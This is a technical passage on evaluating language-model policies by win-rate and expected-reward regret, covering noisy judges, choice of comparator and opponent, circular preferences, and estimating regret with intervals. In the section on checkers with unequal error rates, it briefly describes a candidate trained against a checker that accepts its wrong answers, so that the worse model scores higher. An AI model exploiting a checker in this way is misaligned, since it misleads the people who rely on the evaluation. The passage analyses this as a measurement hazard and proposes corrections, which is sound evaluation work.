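So far the better response has always won. If the judge is noisy, we replace the outcome of each game with its probability:

W_q(π) = E[ P(y preferred to y′) ]

with y from π and y′ from q. This is the ordinary win rate of Zhang and Ranganath, and the formula with half credit for ties is the special case in which the probability is 1, ½ or 0. As *Faster WIND* (2024), a paper on training models to imitate Best-of-N, points out, one can maximise a win rate without an explicit reward model as long as the preference probabilities are well defined.

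The formula also shows when an evaluator can forbid ties. If judges must pick a winner and toss a fair coin between equally good responses, the expected score is the same as with half credit. Other tiebreakers can make the score badly wrong. Suppose judges pick the longer of two equally good responses, and the candidate's responses are always longer than the opponent's while the comparator's are always shorter. Against the opponent with a 50% success rate, the candidate gets every tie and scores 0.85, while the comparator gets none and scores 0.40. The regret is −0.45, even though the comparator is right more often.

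Noise without such a bias has a simpler effect on binary rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, a judge prefers a response with reward 1 to one with reward 0 with probability 0.731, and is equally likely to choose either of two responses with the same reward. The win rate is therefore

W_q(π) = ½ + 0.231 (p − p_q)

The factor of ½ is now about 0.23, and the regret in the 80% and 70% example falls from 0.05 to 0.023. If the judge picks the correct response over an incorrect one with probability a, the factor is a − ½. A judge who is right 90% of the time gives a regret of 0.04 in the same example, and one who guesses gives zero for every pair of policies. Switching to a less reliable judge therefore shrinks the regret towards zero even if the candidate has not improved, so two win-rate regrets are comparable only if the judges are equally reliable.

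With more than two levels of reward, noise can also change which policy has the higher win rate. Policies A and B from the previous section had win rates of 0.9 and 0.4 with a noise-free judge. If A's good response earned 1.2 instead of 2, those win rates would stay the same, but under Bradley–Terry A's would be 0.52 and B's 0.56, because a noisy judge prefers a reward of 1.2 to the opponent's 1 only slightly more than half the time.

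### Win rate as a rank among the opponent's responses

A win rate is an average over two random responses, and we can take the average over the opponent's response first. Returning to a noise-free judge, fix a response y and ask how it does against q:

G_q(y) = P( r\*(y′) < r\*(y) ) + ½ P( r\*(y′) = r\*(y) )

This is the share of the opponent's responses that are worse than y, plus half the share that are equally good. In other words, it is the rank of y among the opponent's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over the policy's own responses then gives

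W_q(π) = E[ G_q(y) ], with y drawn from π

Sriraman and Block prove this with the reference model as the opponent, and extend it to other opponents. Beirami and colleagues also prove it, and call G_q(y) the calibrated reward. The formula is that of expected reward, J(π) = E[r\*(y)], with the rank in place of the true reward. Win-rate regret is therefore expected-reward regret on a scale that the opponent determines.

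An example from Beirami and colleagues has three possible responses, which we can call poor, fair and excellent. The opponent gives them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The table adds a stronger opponent.

| | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the first opponent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Rank against the first opponent | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability under the stronger opponent | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
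| Rank against the stronger opponent | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

(Beirami and colleagues print 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 for the first opponent, but that seems to be a slip. Their own formula gives the values in the table, and only these average to the ½ that a policy must score against itself.)

Suppose half of the comparator's responses are fair and half are excellent, while all of the candidate's are fair. Against the first opponent, the comparator scores 0.775 and the candidate scores 0.60, so the regret is 0.175, whether the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 1,000. Against the second, stronger opponent, the regret is 0.225. It changes because the difference in score between adjacent grades is half the opponent's combined probability of giving a response of either grade. The difference between fair and excellent is therefore 0.35 against the first opponent and 0.45 against the second.

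This also explains why the opponent cancels when rewards are binary. Two grades have only one step between them, and the opponent's probabilities for the two grades add up to 1, so the step always counts for ½. With three or more grades, the opponent determines how much each step counts, so changing the opponent can change which of two policies ranks higher.

If the scorer is perfect and ties are negligible, the best of N responses from the reference model has an average rank of N/(N + 1) among that model's responses, which is 0.8 for N = 4. Beirami and colleagues prove that Best-of-N's win rate against the reference model can never exceed N/(N + 1), and that ties lower the win rate. When each response is either right or wrong and the reference model is right half the time, the win rate approaches only 0.75 as N grows, although the success rate approaches 100%.

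Developers can also use the rank as a training reward. *InfAlign* (2024), a method for training a model to suit the procedure that will later select among its responses, samples several reference responses to a prompt, sorts them by reward-model score and computes where a new response would rank among them. This puts every prompt on the same scale, so a prompt with unusually large scores does not dominate the training. The rank is accurate only if the reward model orders the responses correctly.

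This scale counts a better response as an improvement only if it beats more of the opponent's responses. If the opponent never writes anything better than fair, an excellent response and a good one both have rank 1, so a policy gains nothing by moving from the good one to the excellent one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) favours win rate when the only evidence is binary preferences, but acknowledges that win rate is inappropriate when rewards have an absolute scale, because a large win should then count for more than a small one.

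The same is true of large losses. Levtsov and Ustalov appended long random strings to 5% of the outputs of several text generators. The damaged versions fell close to the bottom of the ranking under two measures based on distance from the correct text. The pairwise ranking hardly changed, because a damaged output could count as only one loss in each comparison, however bad it was.

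## Choosing the comparator and the opponent

Every regret requires a comparator, and a win-rate regret also requires an opponent. The comparator determines how good the candidate must be for its regret to reach zero, and the opponent determines how much each improvement lowers the regret. The data don't determine either choice, and either one can make a mediocre policy look good.

### What to use as a comparator

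The obvious comparator gives the best possible response to every prompt, so regret against it measures all the remaining room for improvement. But if every prompt has a correct response, this regret is just the failure rate. A policy that solves 60% of problems has a regret of 0.4 whether the problems are school exercises or research questions, so subtracting the comparator's reward does not correct for difficulty. The best response may also be one that the reference model would never write, in which case choosing among its samples cannot bring the regret to zero.

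A less extreme comparator trades reward against distance from the reference model. Developers often train a policy to maximise its mean reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The comparator is the policy that maximises this objective under the true reward r\*. Its probability for each response y is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r\*(y)/β). On the maths question, which the reference model gets right 40% of the time, this comparator is right 64% of the time with β = 1 and 97% with β = 0.25.

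A third option is the reference model restricted to the best fraction of its own responses, say the best 2% by true reward. This comparator's success rate depends on how often the reference model solves the problem. If the reference model solves it 1% of the time, half of its best 2% of responses are correct, so the comparator's success rate is 50%. If the reference model never solves the problem, neither does the comparator. This comparator is well suited to judging selection procedures, because regret against it measures only how well they find the good responses that the reference model already writes.

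The comparator can also be an actual model, which an evaluator can sample from without knowing the true reward. Regret against a stronger model shows how much room there is for improvement, but it combines the weakness of the reference model with the faults of the selection procedure. The currently deployed model is a useful comparator when deciding whether to replace it, since negative regret is a reason to do so.

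The table shows how much the choice matters on the maths question. The two candidates are a single sample from the reference model and Best-of-4 with a perfect scorer.

| Comparator | Its success rate | Regret of a single sample (right 40%) | Regret of Best-of-4 (right 87%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model itself | 0.40 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Best policy under a KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | −0.23 |
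| A stronger model | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| The reference model's correct responses only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

Zero regret is easy to achieve against a weak comparator. If the comparator is the reference model, a single sample from that model achieves it without a reward model. Best-of-1,000 with the faulty scorer from the first section gets the sum right 37% of the time, and its regret against the reference model is only 0.03. That looks almost acceptable, but the same scorer would have achieved about 98% with N = 20. A regret is therefore hard to interpret unless the comparator's score is reported with it.

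A more demanding comparator does not always give a better guarantee. The candidate's shortfall from the best response is the comparator's shortfall plus the candidate's regret against the comparator. Suppose a theorem limits regret to 0.15 against a comparator that is always right, and to 0.02 against one that is right 90% of the time. The first bound guarantees that the candidate is right at least 85% of the time, and the second guarantees at least 88%.

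### Targets that a training method can reach

Some methods cannot match an ambitious comparator however much data they have. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, look for a comparator that methods can match when they train a policy directly on a fixed set of judged pairs. The best known of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and raises the policy's probability of each pair's winner relative to the loser, starting from the reference model's probabilities.

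A low training loss does not show that such a policy gives good responses. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a policy can rank every pair correctly while giving the two responses almost equal probabilities. A policy that gives the better of two responses 51% of the time and the worse one 49% ranks them correctly but is still wrong almost half the time.

One analysis uses as its benchmark the policy that minimises the expected training loss on each pair of responses separately, and assumes that the method can represent this policy. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry and the method is DPO, the benchmark is the best policy under a KL penalty. The analysis then bounds how far the trained policy can be from the benchmark. The bound is tighter if the data cover the benchmark's responses well and the loss function curves sharply around its minimum. In a small summarisation experiment, a squared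 loss did better than DPO's logistic loss, which has less favourable curvature.

This benchmark is good for testing whether a method achieves what its designers intended, but it changes with the method. For example, some variants of DPO leave the reference model's probabilities out of the loss, so their benchmark doesn't depend on the reference model. Two methods can therefore have zero regret against their own benchmarks and still produce different policies. To decide which method is better, we need to compare both with the same target.

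The target also affects how quickly regret falls as data accumulate. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) considers a learner that fits a Bradley–Terry reward to n comparisons. Earlier work graded the resulting policy by its mean reward minus the KL penalty, compared it with the policy that maximizes this quantity, and guaranteed that regret falls in proportion to 1/n. Kang grades only the response that the fitted reward ranks first, comparing it with the best response the reference model could write, and this regret falls exponentially in n.

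Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy under the penalty gives the better response 73% of the time. If the learner overestimates the reward gap as 2, its policy gives the better response 88% of the time. The fitted reward ranks the better response first, so its regret by Kang's measure is zero. The penalised regret is 0.067, because the learner's policy is further from the reference model than is optimal for the true gap. On mean reward alone, the learner's policy scores higher than the best penalised policy, so its regret is −0.15.

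The exponential rate requires the strong assumption that the best response exceeds every alternative by at least some fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers. With some technical conditions, the regret is then either zero or at least some fixed size. The learner therefore has positive regret only if the sample of comparisons is misleading by more than a fixed amount, and the probability of this falls exponentially as the sample grows.

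A fixed margin is plausible for a short list of distinct answers, but less so for the tenant's request. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* observes that a language model can write the same answer in many superficially different forms. The best reply to the tenant will therefore have near-copies with almost the same reward. Kang defends the theory as concerning differences that users would notice. That is reasonable, but the exponential rate then describes open-ended responses only if someone first groups the near-copies together.

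### Measuring how far away a comparator is

Whether a selection procedure can match a comparator depends on how much more often the comparator gives its favoured responses than the reference model does. Write

w(y) = π\*(y) / π_ref(y)

for this ratio. The two central papers summarise it in four ways:

average coverage: C = E[w(y)], with y drawn from the comparator

uniform coverage: C_∞ = the largest value of w(y)

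χ²-divergence: E[(w(y) − 1)²], with y drawn from the reference model

E_M-divergence: E[max(w(y) − M, 0)], with y drawn from the reference model

A high value of C or C_∞ means the reference model covers the comparator badly. Both equal 1 if the two policies are identical.

The χ²-divergence contains the same information as average coverage, C. Sriraman and Block define it as E[(w − 1)²] under the reference model, which expands to E[w²] − 2E[w] + 1. E[w²] is C, and E[w] is 1 because the comparator's probabilities add up to 1, so the χ²-divergence is C − 1. Huang and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front, which makes theirs (C − 1)/2, so constants need adjusting when carried from one paper to the other.

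The E_M-divergence is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the reference model's. If we cap the comparator at M times the reference probability and move this excess to other responses, its success rate or win rate falls by at most the E_M-divergence, because both rates lie between 0 and 1. For example, if E_20 is 0.01, some policy that never exceeds 20 times the reference probability scores within 0.01 of the comparator. M also indicates how many samples a selection procedure needs. Sriraman and Block cite a 2023 theorem by Adam Block and Yury Polyanskiy that imitating the comparator to within an error ε takes at least about M samples, where M is the level at which the E_M-divergence falls to ε.

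Two comparators show how differently these measures can behave. The "top-2%" comparator is the reference model restricted to its best 2% of responses. The "rare-favourites" comparator gives probability 0.001 to a set of responses that the reference model writes with probability 0.0000001, and otherwise follows the reference model.

| | Top-2% | Rare-favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 50 | 11 |
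| Uniform coverage | 50 | 10,000 |
| χ²-divergence, Sriraman and Block | 49 | 10 |
| χ²-divergence, Huang and colleagues | 24.5 | 5 |
| E_20 | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| E_50 | 0 | 0.001 |

For the top-2% comparator, w is 50 on the chosen responses and 0 on all others, so both coverages are 50. Its E_M-divergence is 1 − M/50, which reaches zero at M = 50. With a cap of 20, a policy could put at most 40% of its probability on the best 2% of responses.

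For the rare-favourites comparator, w is 10,000 on the rare set and just under 1 on everything else, so average coverage is 0.001 × 10,000 plus about 1, or 11. A single sample from the reference model already comes within 0.001 of this comparator's success rate or win rate, because the two policies differ on only a thousandth of responses. The E_M-divergence reflects this, but by uniform coverage, the comparator is 200 times harder to match than the top-2% one.

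The rare responses can matter more when the reward has no upper limit. If each were worth 100,000, they would add 100 to the comparator's mean reward. A policy that never produced them would then have a large expected-reward regret, but its win-rate regret would still be at most 0.001.

Uniform coverage is especially demanding for long responses, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its pieces. If a comparator is 2% more likely than the reference model to choose each piece of a 500-piece response, w for that response is about 20,000. Huang and colleagues note that C_∞ can be exponentially large while C stays small, and they state their guarantees in terms of both coverages. Sriraman and Block consider a limit on the largest ratio unrealistic for modern language models unless rewards are binary, and they state their guarantees in terms of the E_M-divergence.

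Coverage also gives a reason to spread a comparator over many good responses. Correct answers to the maths question make up 40% of the reference model's responses, so restricting the reference model to them gives a comparator with both coverages equal to 2.5. A comparator that always gives one particular wording of the correct derivation also has a success rate of 100%, but if the reference model produces that wording once in a million samples, both of its coverages are a million. The wording doesn't matter to someone who asks for the sum, so the comparator that allows any correct response is the better standard.

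The form of a penalty matters for the same reason. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1. Under a KL penalty, the best policy can multiply a response's reference probability by as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Huang and colleagues study a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, under which the multiplier grows linearly with the reward rather than exponentially and cannot exceed 11.

Someone who does not know the true reward cannot compute the coverage of most of these comparators. The top-2% comparator is an exception, because its coverage is 50 whatever the rewards are, provided that no ties fall at the cut-off.

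### Three equally good policies that beat each other in a circle

The choice of opponent can determine which of two policies looks better, even if one true reward ranks every response and the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose each of three policies picks uniformly at random from its own three responses. The rewards are 2, 4 and 9 for policy A's responses, 1, 6 and 8 for policy B's, and 3, 5 and 7 for policy C's. All three policies have a mean reward of 5, so the expected-reward regret between any two of them is zero.

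When A plays B, there are nine equally likely pairs of responses. A's 9 beats all three of B's responses, and A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, so A wins five times in nine. By the same count, B beats C five times in nine, and C beats A five times in nine. If we take A as the comparator and B as the candidate, we get the following regrets.

| Opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | B's regret against A |
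|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 | −0.11 |

A different policy ranks first against each opponent. Against C, B does better than A. A's score of 9 counts for no more than B's 8, because both beat all of C's responses, but B's 6 beats two of them while A's 4 beats only one.

A natural remedy is to average each policy's win rate against all three, but someone still has to choose the pool of opponents, and that choice affects the result. If the pool contains each policy once, the opponent is in effect a policy that draws from all nine responses equally often, and A, B and C each have a win rate of exactly ½ against it. If the pool contains C twice, B's average win rate rises to 0.514 and A's falls to 0.486. A company could therefore change the order of its competitors in a tournament by entering two nearly identical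 models.

Training on comparisons involves a hidden opponent of the same kind. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents a theorem that Bradley–Terry training, given unlimited comparisons and a separate, unrestricted score for each response, ranks responses by how often they beat a random response from the pool that supplied the comparisons. Voting theorists call this win rate the Borda score. The theorem holds even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Ranking responses by such a reward model therefore means accepting the comparison pool as the opponent, and adding near-copies of one response to the pool can change the order of the others.

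The reference model is the simplest single opponent to analyse, but it is too weak to separate good policies. If there are no ties, a policy that samples from the best 2% of the reference model's responses has a win rate of 0.99 against it, and one that samples from the best 1% has a win rate of 0.995. The regret between the two policies is only 0.005, although the second beats the first three times in four. Using the comparator as the opponent avoids this problem, because the candidate is then compared directly with its target.

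A strong outside model is harder to fit into the theory. Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's pairwise error only on responses from the reference model. Their results for other opponents therefore assume that the opponent's probability of giving any response is at most L times the reference model's, and the guarantees weaken in proportion to L. If the reference model is small and the opponent is a much larger model with a different style, L could be enormous.

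### When the preferences themselves run in a circle

In the example with A, B and C, the circle disappears if we look at single responses, because 9 beats 8 and 8 beats 7. People's combined preferences can also run in a circle over single responses. Suppose the tenant can get a warm reply, a precise one or a short one, and three equally large groups of judges rank them as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
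|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Warm | Precise | Short |
| Group 2 | Precise | Short | Warm |
| Group 3 | Short | Warm | Precise |

Each judge ranks the responses consistently, but two thirds of the judges prefer the warm response to the precise one, two thirds prefer the precise one to the short one, and two thirds prefer the short one to the warm one. The majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no best response for a comparator to give.

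Game theory has a replacement, called a Nash policy. In the game, two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response wins the comparison gets a point. A Nash policy has a win rate of at least ½ against every opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists if the number of possible responses is finite. In the tenant example, the Nash policy gives each of the three replies a third of the time.

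The duality gap measures how far a policy π falls short of this. It is the highest win rate that any policy achieves against π, minus the lowest win rate that π has against any opponent. What one policy wins the other loses, so the highest win rate against π is 1 minus π's lowest, and

duality gap of π = 1 − 2 × min over q of W_q(π)

A policy that always gives the warm reply wins a third of its games against one that always gives the short reply, so its gap is 1/3. Mixing warm and precise equally reduces the gap to 1/6, and the Nash policy has a gap of zero. Half the gap is a win-rate regret in which the rival that beats the policy most often is both the comparator and the opponent, so an evaluator who uses this regret doesn't have to choose either one.

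The Nash policy and the average over a pool can favour different responses. Suppose warm now beats precise 90% of the time, while precise beats short and short beats warm 60% of the time. Against an equal mix of the three replies, warm has the highest win rate, at 0.60, followed by short at 0.50 and precise at 0.40. The Nash policy gives the short reply two thirds of the time and the other two a sixth each. Short loses only to precise, and warm beats precise so often that a few warm replies make up for those losses.

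The better standard depends on what the evaluation is for. The tenant receives one reply and faces no rival studying the policy's weaknesses, so an average over the alternatives they might realistically have received seems more relevant than the worst case. The duality gap is more useful for guarding against a convenient choice of opponent. But it is hard to measure because nobody can test a policy against every possible opponent, and testing against a dozen gives only a lower bound on the gap. A gap of zero means that judges do not prefer any available alternative, but the responses could still be bad.

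Nash policies are also hard to learn from a fixed dataset. Agarwal and colleagues chose their weaker benchmark because Swamy and colleagues had shown in 2024 that methods of the DPO type cannot reach the Nash policy in general. In the example with three groups of judges, if the dataset compares each pair of replies equally often, every reply wins half of its comparisons overall, so DPO leaves the reference model unchanged, however much data of this kind it is given. If the reference model gives the warm reply 80% of the time and the others 10% each, so does the trained policy, and a policy that always gives the short reply beats it 62% of the time.

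### Rankings that change with the opponent

Several public rankings of language models use a single opponent. AlpacaEval compares every model with GPT-4-Turbo on 805 instructions, and another language model judges the responses. Arena-Hard, whose second version has 750 harder prompts, also uses one fixed opponent. Chatbot Arena instead fits Bradley–Terry scores to its users' comparisons, so each model's score depends on its results against many opponents.

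*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of opponent matters on AlpacaEval. It used each of 20 models in turn as the opponent and ranked all 20 by win rate each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. The rankings are more alike than these figures suggest, because two neighbours that swap places change two of the 20 positions. Still, a developer could move a model from sixth place to fifth by changing the opponent.

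Xu and colleagues attribute this instability to circular preferences in the judge. They tested four sets of three models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4% and 8% of the instructions produced a circular preference, and the rate was highest for three models of similar strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23%. When they showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged over all the instructions, they found no circular preferences between the models overall.

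The sizes of the win rates were still somewhat inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo won half its games against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Xu and colleagues count this as a mild failure of the judge, but a perfect judge can also produce such a gap, as it does by a larger margin with policies A, B and C. The circular preferences on single instructions are good evidence against the judge, but changes in the ranking of whole models are not, because a consistent judge can produce them too.

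Their remedy is to have every model play every other and then fit Bradley–Terry scores. Combined with a correction for response length, this raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement is small, and the number of matches grows with the square of the number of models. They also propose a tournament that places each new model by pairing it with models of similar strength. A model joining a field of 20 then needs about five matches instead of one against every model. This tournament ranked models almost as well as the full one.

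*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on Arena-Hard, with 22 models, five judges and more than 850,000 comparisons. It compares the ranking from each single opponent with the ranking from all pairs, using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a correlation of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model, with 0.818. Relative to the all-pairs ranking, using Gemma as the opponent reverses about 5 of the 231 pairs of models, and using o3 reverses about 21.

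The likely reason is that o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so the results on those prompts did not help to rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if their results against the opponent differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the highest share for any opponent. A very weak opponent does not help to rank the models either, because they all beat it.

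Agreement with human judgement depended even more on the opponent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking ranged from 0.324 when the opponent was o3 to 0.581 when it was Qwen3 32B. Another table in the paper gives a narrower range for the same judge, from 0.371 to 0.562. The gap in correlation between the best and worst opponents was 0.18 to 0.31, depending on which of the five judges was used. When all pairs were compared, replacing the worst judge with the best changed the correlation by 0.18. The choice of opponent therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of judge, which usually gets far more attention.

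The ranking from all pairs is also an imperfect standard. With DeepSeek-V3, its correlation with the human ranking was only 0.495, so the two disagree on about a quarter of all pairs of models. Several single opponents produced rankings that correlated better with the human one, though with 22 opponents, some probably would by luck. The result for o3 is harder to explain by luck, because its ranking was the furthest from both the all-pairs and human rankings, and its correlation stayed far below the average opponent's even with more prompts.

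Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a single opponent when it can be avoided. With three models or fewer, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than using an outside opponent. To test whether a new method improves on an old one, the two should be compared directly. For a full ranking, they recommend an opponent from the middle of the field, and they found that ten prompts are enough to identify the least informative opponents. However, the middle shifts as models improve. AlpacaEval's opponent, GPT-4-Turbo, dates from November 2023, and an opponent that was once near the top eventually loses to almost every new model. Replacing it would separate the new models better, but their win rates would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

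## Estimating regret from judged samples

The win rates in the examples so far came from known probabilities. A real evaluator has only a limited number of prompts, a few responses to each and the verdicts of a judge that makes mistakes. To estimate win-rate regret from these:

1. Fix the prompts, the comparator and the opponent before seeing any verdicts. The prompts should be a random sample of the requests that matter.
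2. For each prompt, draw one response from the comparator, one from the candidate and one from the opponent.
3. Have the judge compare the comparator's response with the opponent's, and the candidate's response with the same opponent response. Ask for each comparison twice, with the two responses in opposite orders.
4. Give each policy 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and average over the two orders. Subtract the candidate's score from the comparator's, which leaves one difference per prompt.
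5. Average the differences over the n prompts to get the estimated regret, and report it with the 95% interval

mean difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. With 500 prompts, a mean difference of 0.06 and s = 0.5, the interval runs from 0.016 to 0.104. With an answer key, the evaluator can skip the opponent.

In this formula, n is the number of prompts, not verdicts. Twenty responses to each of 50 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations, because all twenty responses to a prompt depend on how hard it is. Prompts that are translations of one another, or that ask about the same passage, are not independent either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends grouping such prompts into clusters when computing the standard error, and reporting differences between models question by question.

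### Why the policies should share prompts and opponent responses

For two scores A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is zero when the two policies are judged on separate prompts and against separate opponent responses. Sharing the prompts and opponent responses usually makes it positive. If the opponent writes an unusually good response, both policies are likely to lose to it, and those losses cancel when one policy's score is subtracted from the other's.

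Suppose the comparator answers a prompt correctly 80% of the time, the candidate 70% and the opponent 50%. The difference between the comparator's and candidate's scores has a variance of 0.22 if they face separate opponent responses, and 0.09 if they face the same one. Using the same opponent response therefore requires fewer than half as many judged samples for the same precision.

Sharing prompts can also make the estimate less precise. If the comparator beats the opponent mainly on maths and the candidate beats it mainly on letters, their scores are negatively correlated across prompts, and the difference varies more than it would with separate prompts. The interval above allows for this because it is computed from the per-prompt differences. An interval computed from the two policies' separate standard errors would be too narrow.

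Pairing and averaging can make much smaller differences between models detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems and the analyst treats their results as independent, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to reach conventional significance. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many responses to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because, in most of the model pairs Wang examined, random variation between responses to the same problem caused more noise than the selection of problems. All of this evidence comes from right-or-wrong tests, so the relative size of the two sources of noise could be different for win rates on open-ended requests.

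### Random judge errors

Random judge errors shrink the regret whatever the rewards are, as they did with right-or-wrong responses. If the judge reports the wrong winner with probability η, whichever policies are playing, a true win rate of W becomes

observed win rate = (1 − η)W + η(1 − W) = η + (1 − 2η)W

If the judge mislabels each binary outcome with probability η, a policy with true success rate p has an expected judged success rate of η + (1 − 2η)p. The first η is the same for both policies and cancels when we subtract, so the expected observed regret is 1 − 2η times the true regret. With η = 0.2, a true regret of 0.10 gives an expected observed regret of 0.06.

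That smaller number is harder to distinguish from zero. The variance of a single game's score is at most ¼, so with n independent prompts for each policy, the half-width of the 95% interval is at most 1.96 × √(0.5/n). For the half-width to equal the effect, the evaluator needs about 192 prompts per policy when the effect is 0.10, and about 534 when it is 0.06. These samples are still too small for planning, because the interval would include zero about half the time. Detecting the effect four times out of five takes about 390 and 1,090 prompts per policy, respectively. Someone who knows η can divide the observed regret by 1 − 2η to correct its scale, but the interval widens in proportion.

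Random errors are easy to observe by asking a judge the same question again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two inexpensive OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on more than a quarter of the tasks. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which made the test hard, and their order varied between trials, so the rates also include some order bias. A majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to match the 50-trial majority with 95% probability.

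Not every comparison needs 11 verdicts. Regret is an average over prompts, so errors on individual prompts average out, and adding a prompt usually reduces error more than repeating a judgment. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget for more questions and then for rewordings of them. Majority voting also changes what the evaluator measures. If a judge prefers a response 60% of the time, averaging the verdicts gives the response a score of about 0.6, whereas a majority vote over many verdicts gives it a score close to 1.

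### Checkers that make unequal mistakes

A checker of right-or-wrong answers can make two kinds of mistake. Let a be its false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong response, and b its false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. A policy with a true success rate of p then has

observed success rate = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same for both policies, the estimated regret is the true regret multiplied by 1 − a − b, so it keeps its sign as long as a + b is below 1. But a and b may well differ between the policies if the developer trained the candidate against this checker, because that training rewards any wrong response the checker accepts.

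| | True success rate | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.645 |
| Candidate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.660 |
| Regret | 0.10 | | | −0.015 |

The candidate is worse by ten percentage points and looks slightly better. More prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

If we know the error rates, we can solve the formula for p:

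p = (observed success rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapt it to language models that act as judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set of responses that people have also labelled, and widen the interval to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. They tested this on the win rates of six models in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes as the truth. With a tenth of the votes as the calibration set, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were wide, at roughly ±0.09 to ±0.13.

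The correction works even if the proportion of correct responses differs between the calibration set and the test, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both. If the evaluator in the example above measured the error rates only on the comparator's responses, the candidate's corrected success rate would be 0.72 and the regret −0.02, slightly further from the truth than before the correction. The error rates therefore have to be measured separately for each policy, using labelled responses from that policy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into a statistical model and has a version in which they vary between groups of outputs. That version could handle such a candidate if its responses and the comparator's fall into different groups. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled set to adjust the pass mark of a test instead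 of correcting the score, so it also depends on labels that represent the policy under test.

Once people have labelled responses from both policies, a judge may add little. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong responses, their correction can beat averaging the human labels only when that accuracy is above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

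In this case, a better way to combine the two sources is to take the checker's average verdict on all of a policy's responses and add the average of (human label − checker's verdict) over a random subset of them. Lee and colleagues call this the difference estimator, and it is used in prediction-powered inference. Choosing the subset at random avoids the bias they object to, which arises when the labelled responses differ in success rate from the tested ones. Suppose people label 200 responses from each policy in the table, and the checker's verdicts are free and unlimited. The interval for the regret is then about ±0.09 with the human labels alone, ±0.10 with the Rogan–Gladen correction and ±0.07 with the difference estimator. The difference estimator needs no assumption about error rates and works just as well for pairwise verdicts.

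### Order, length and the choice of judge

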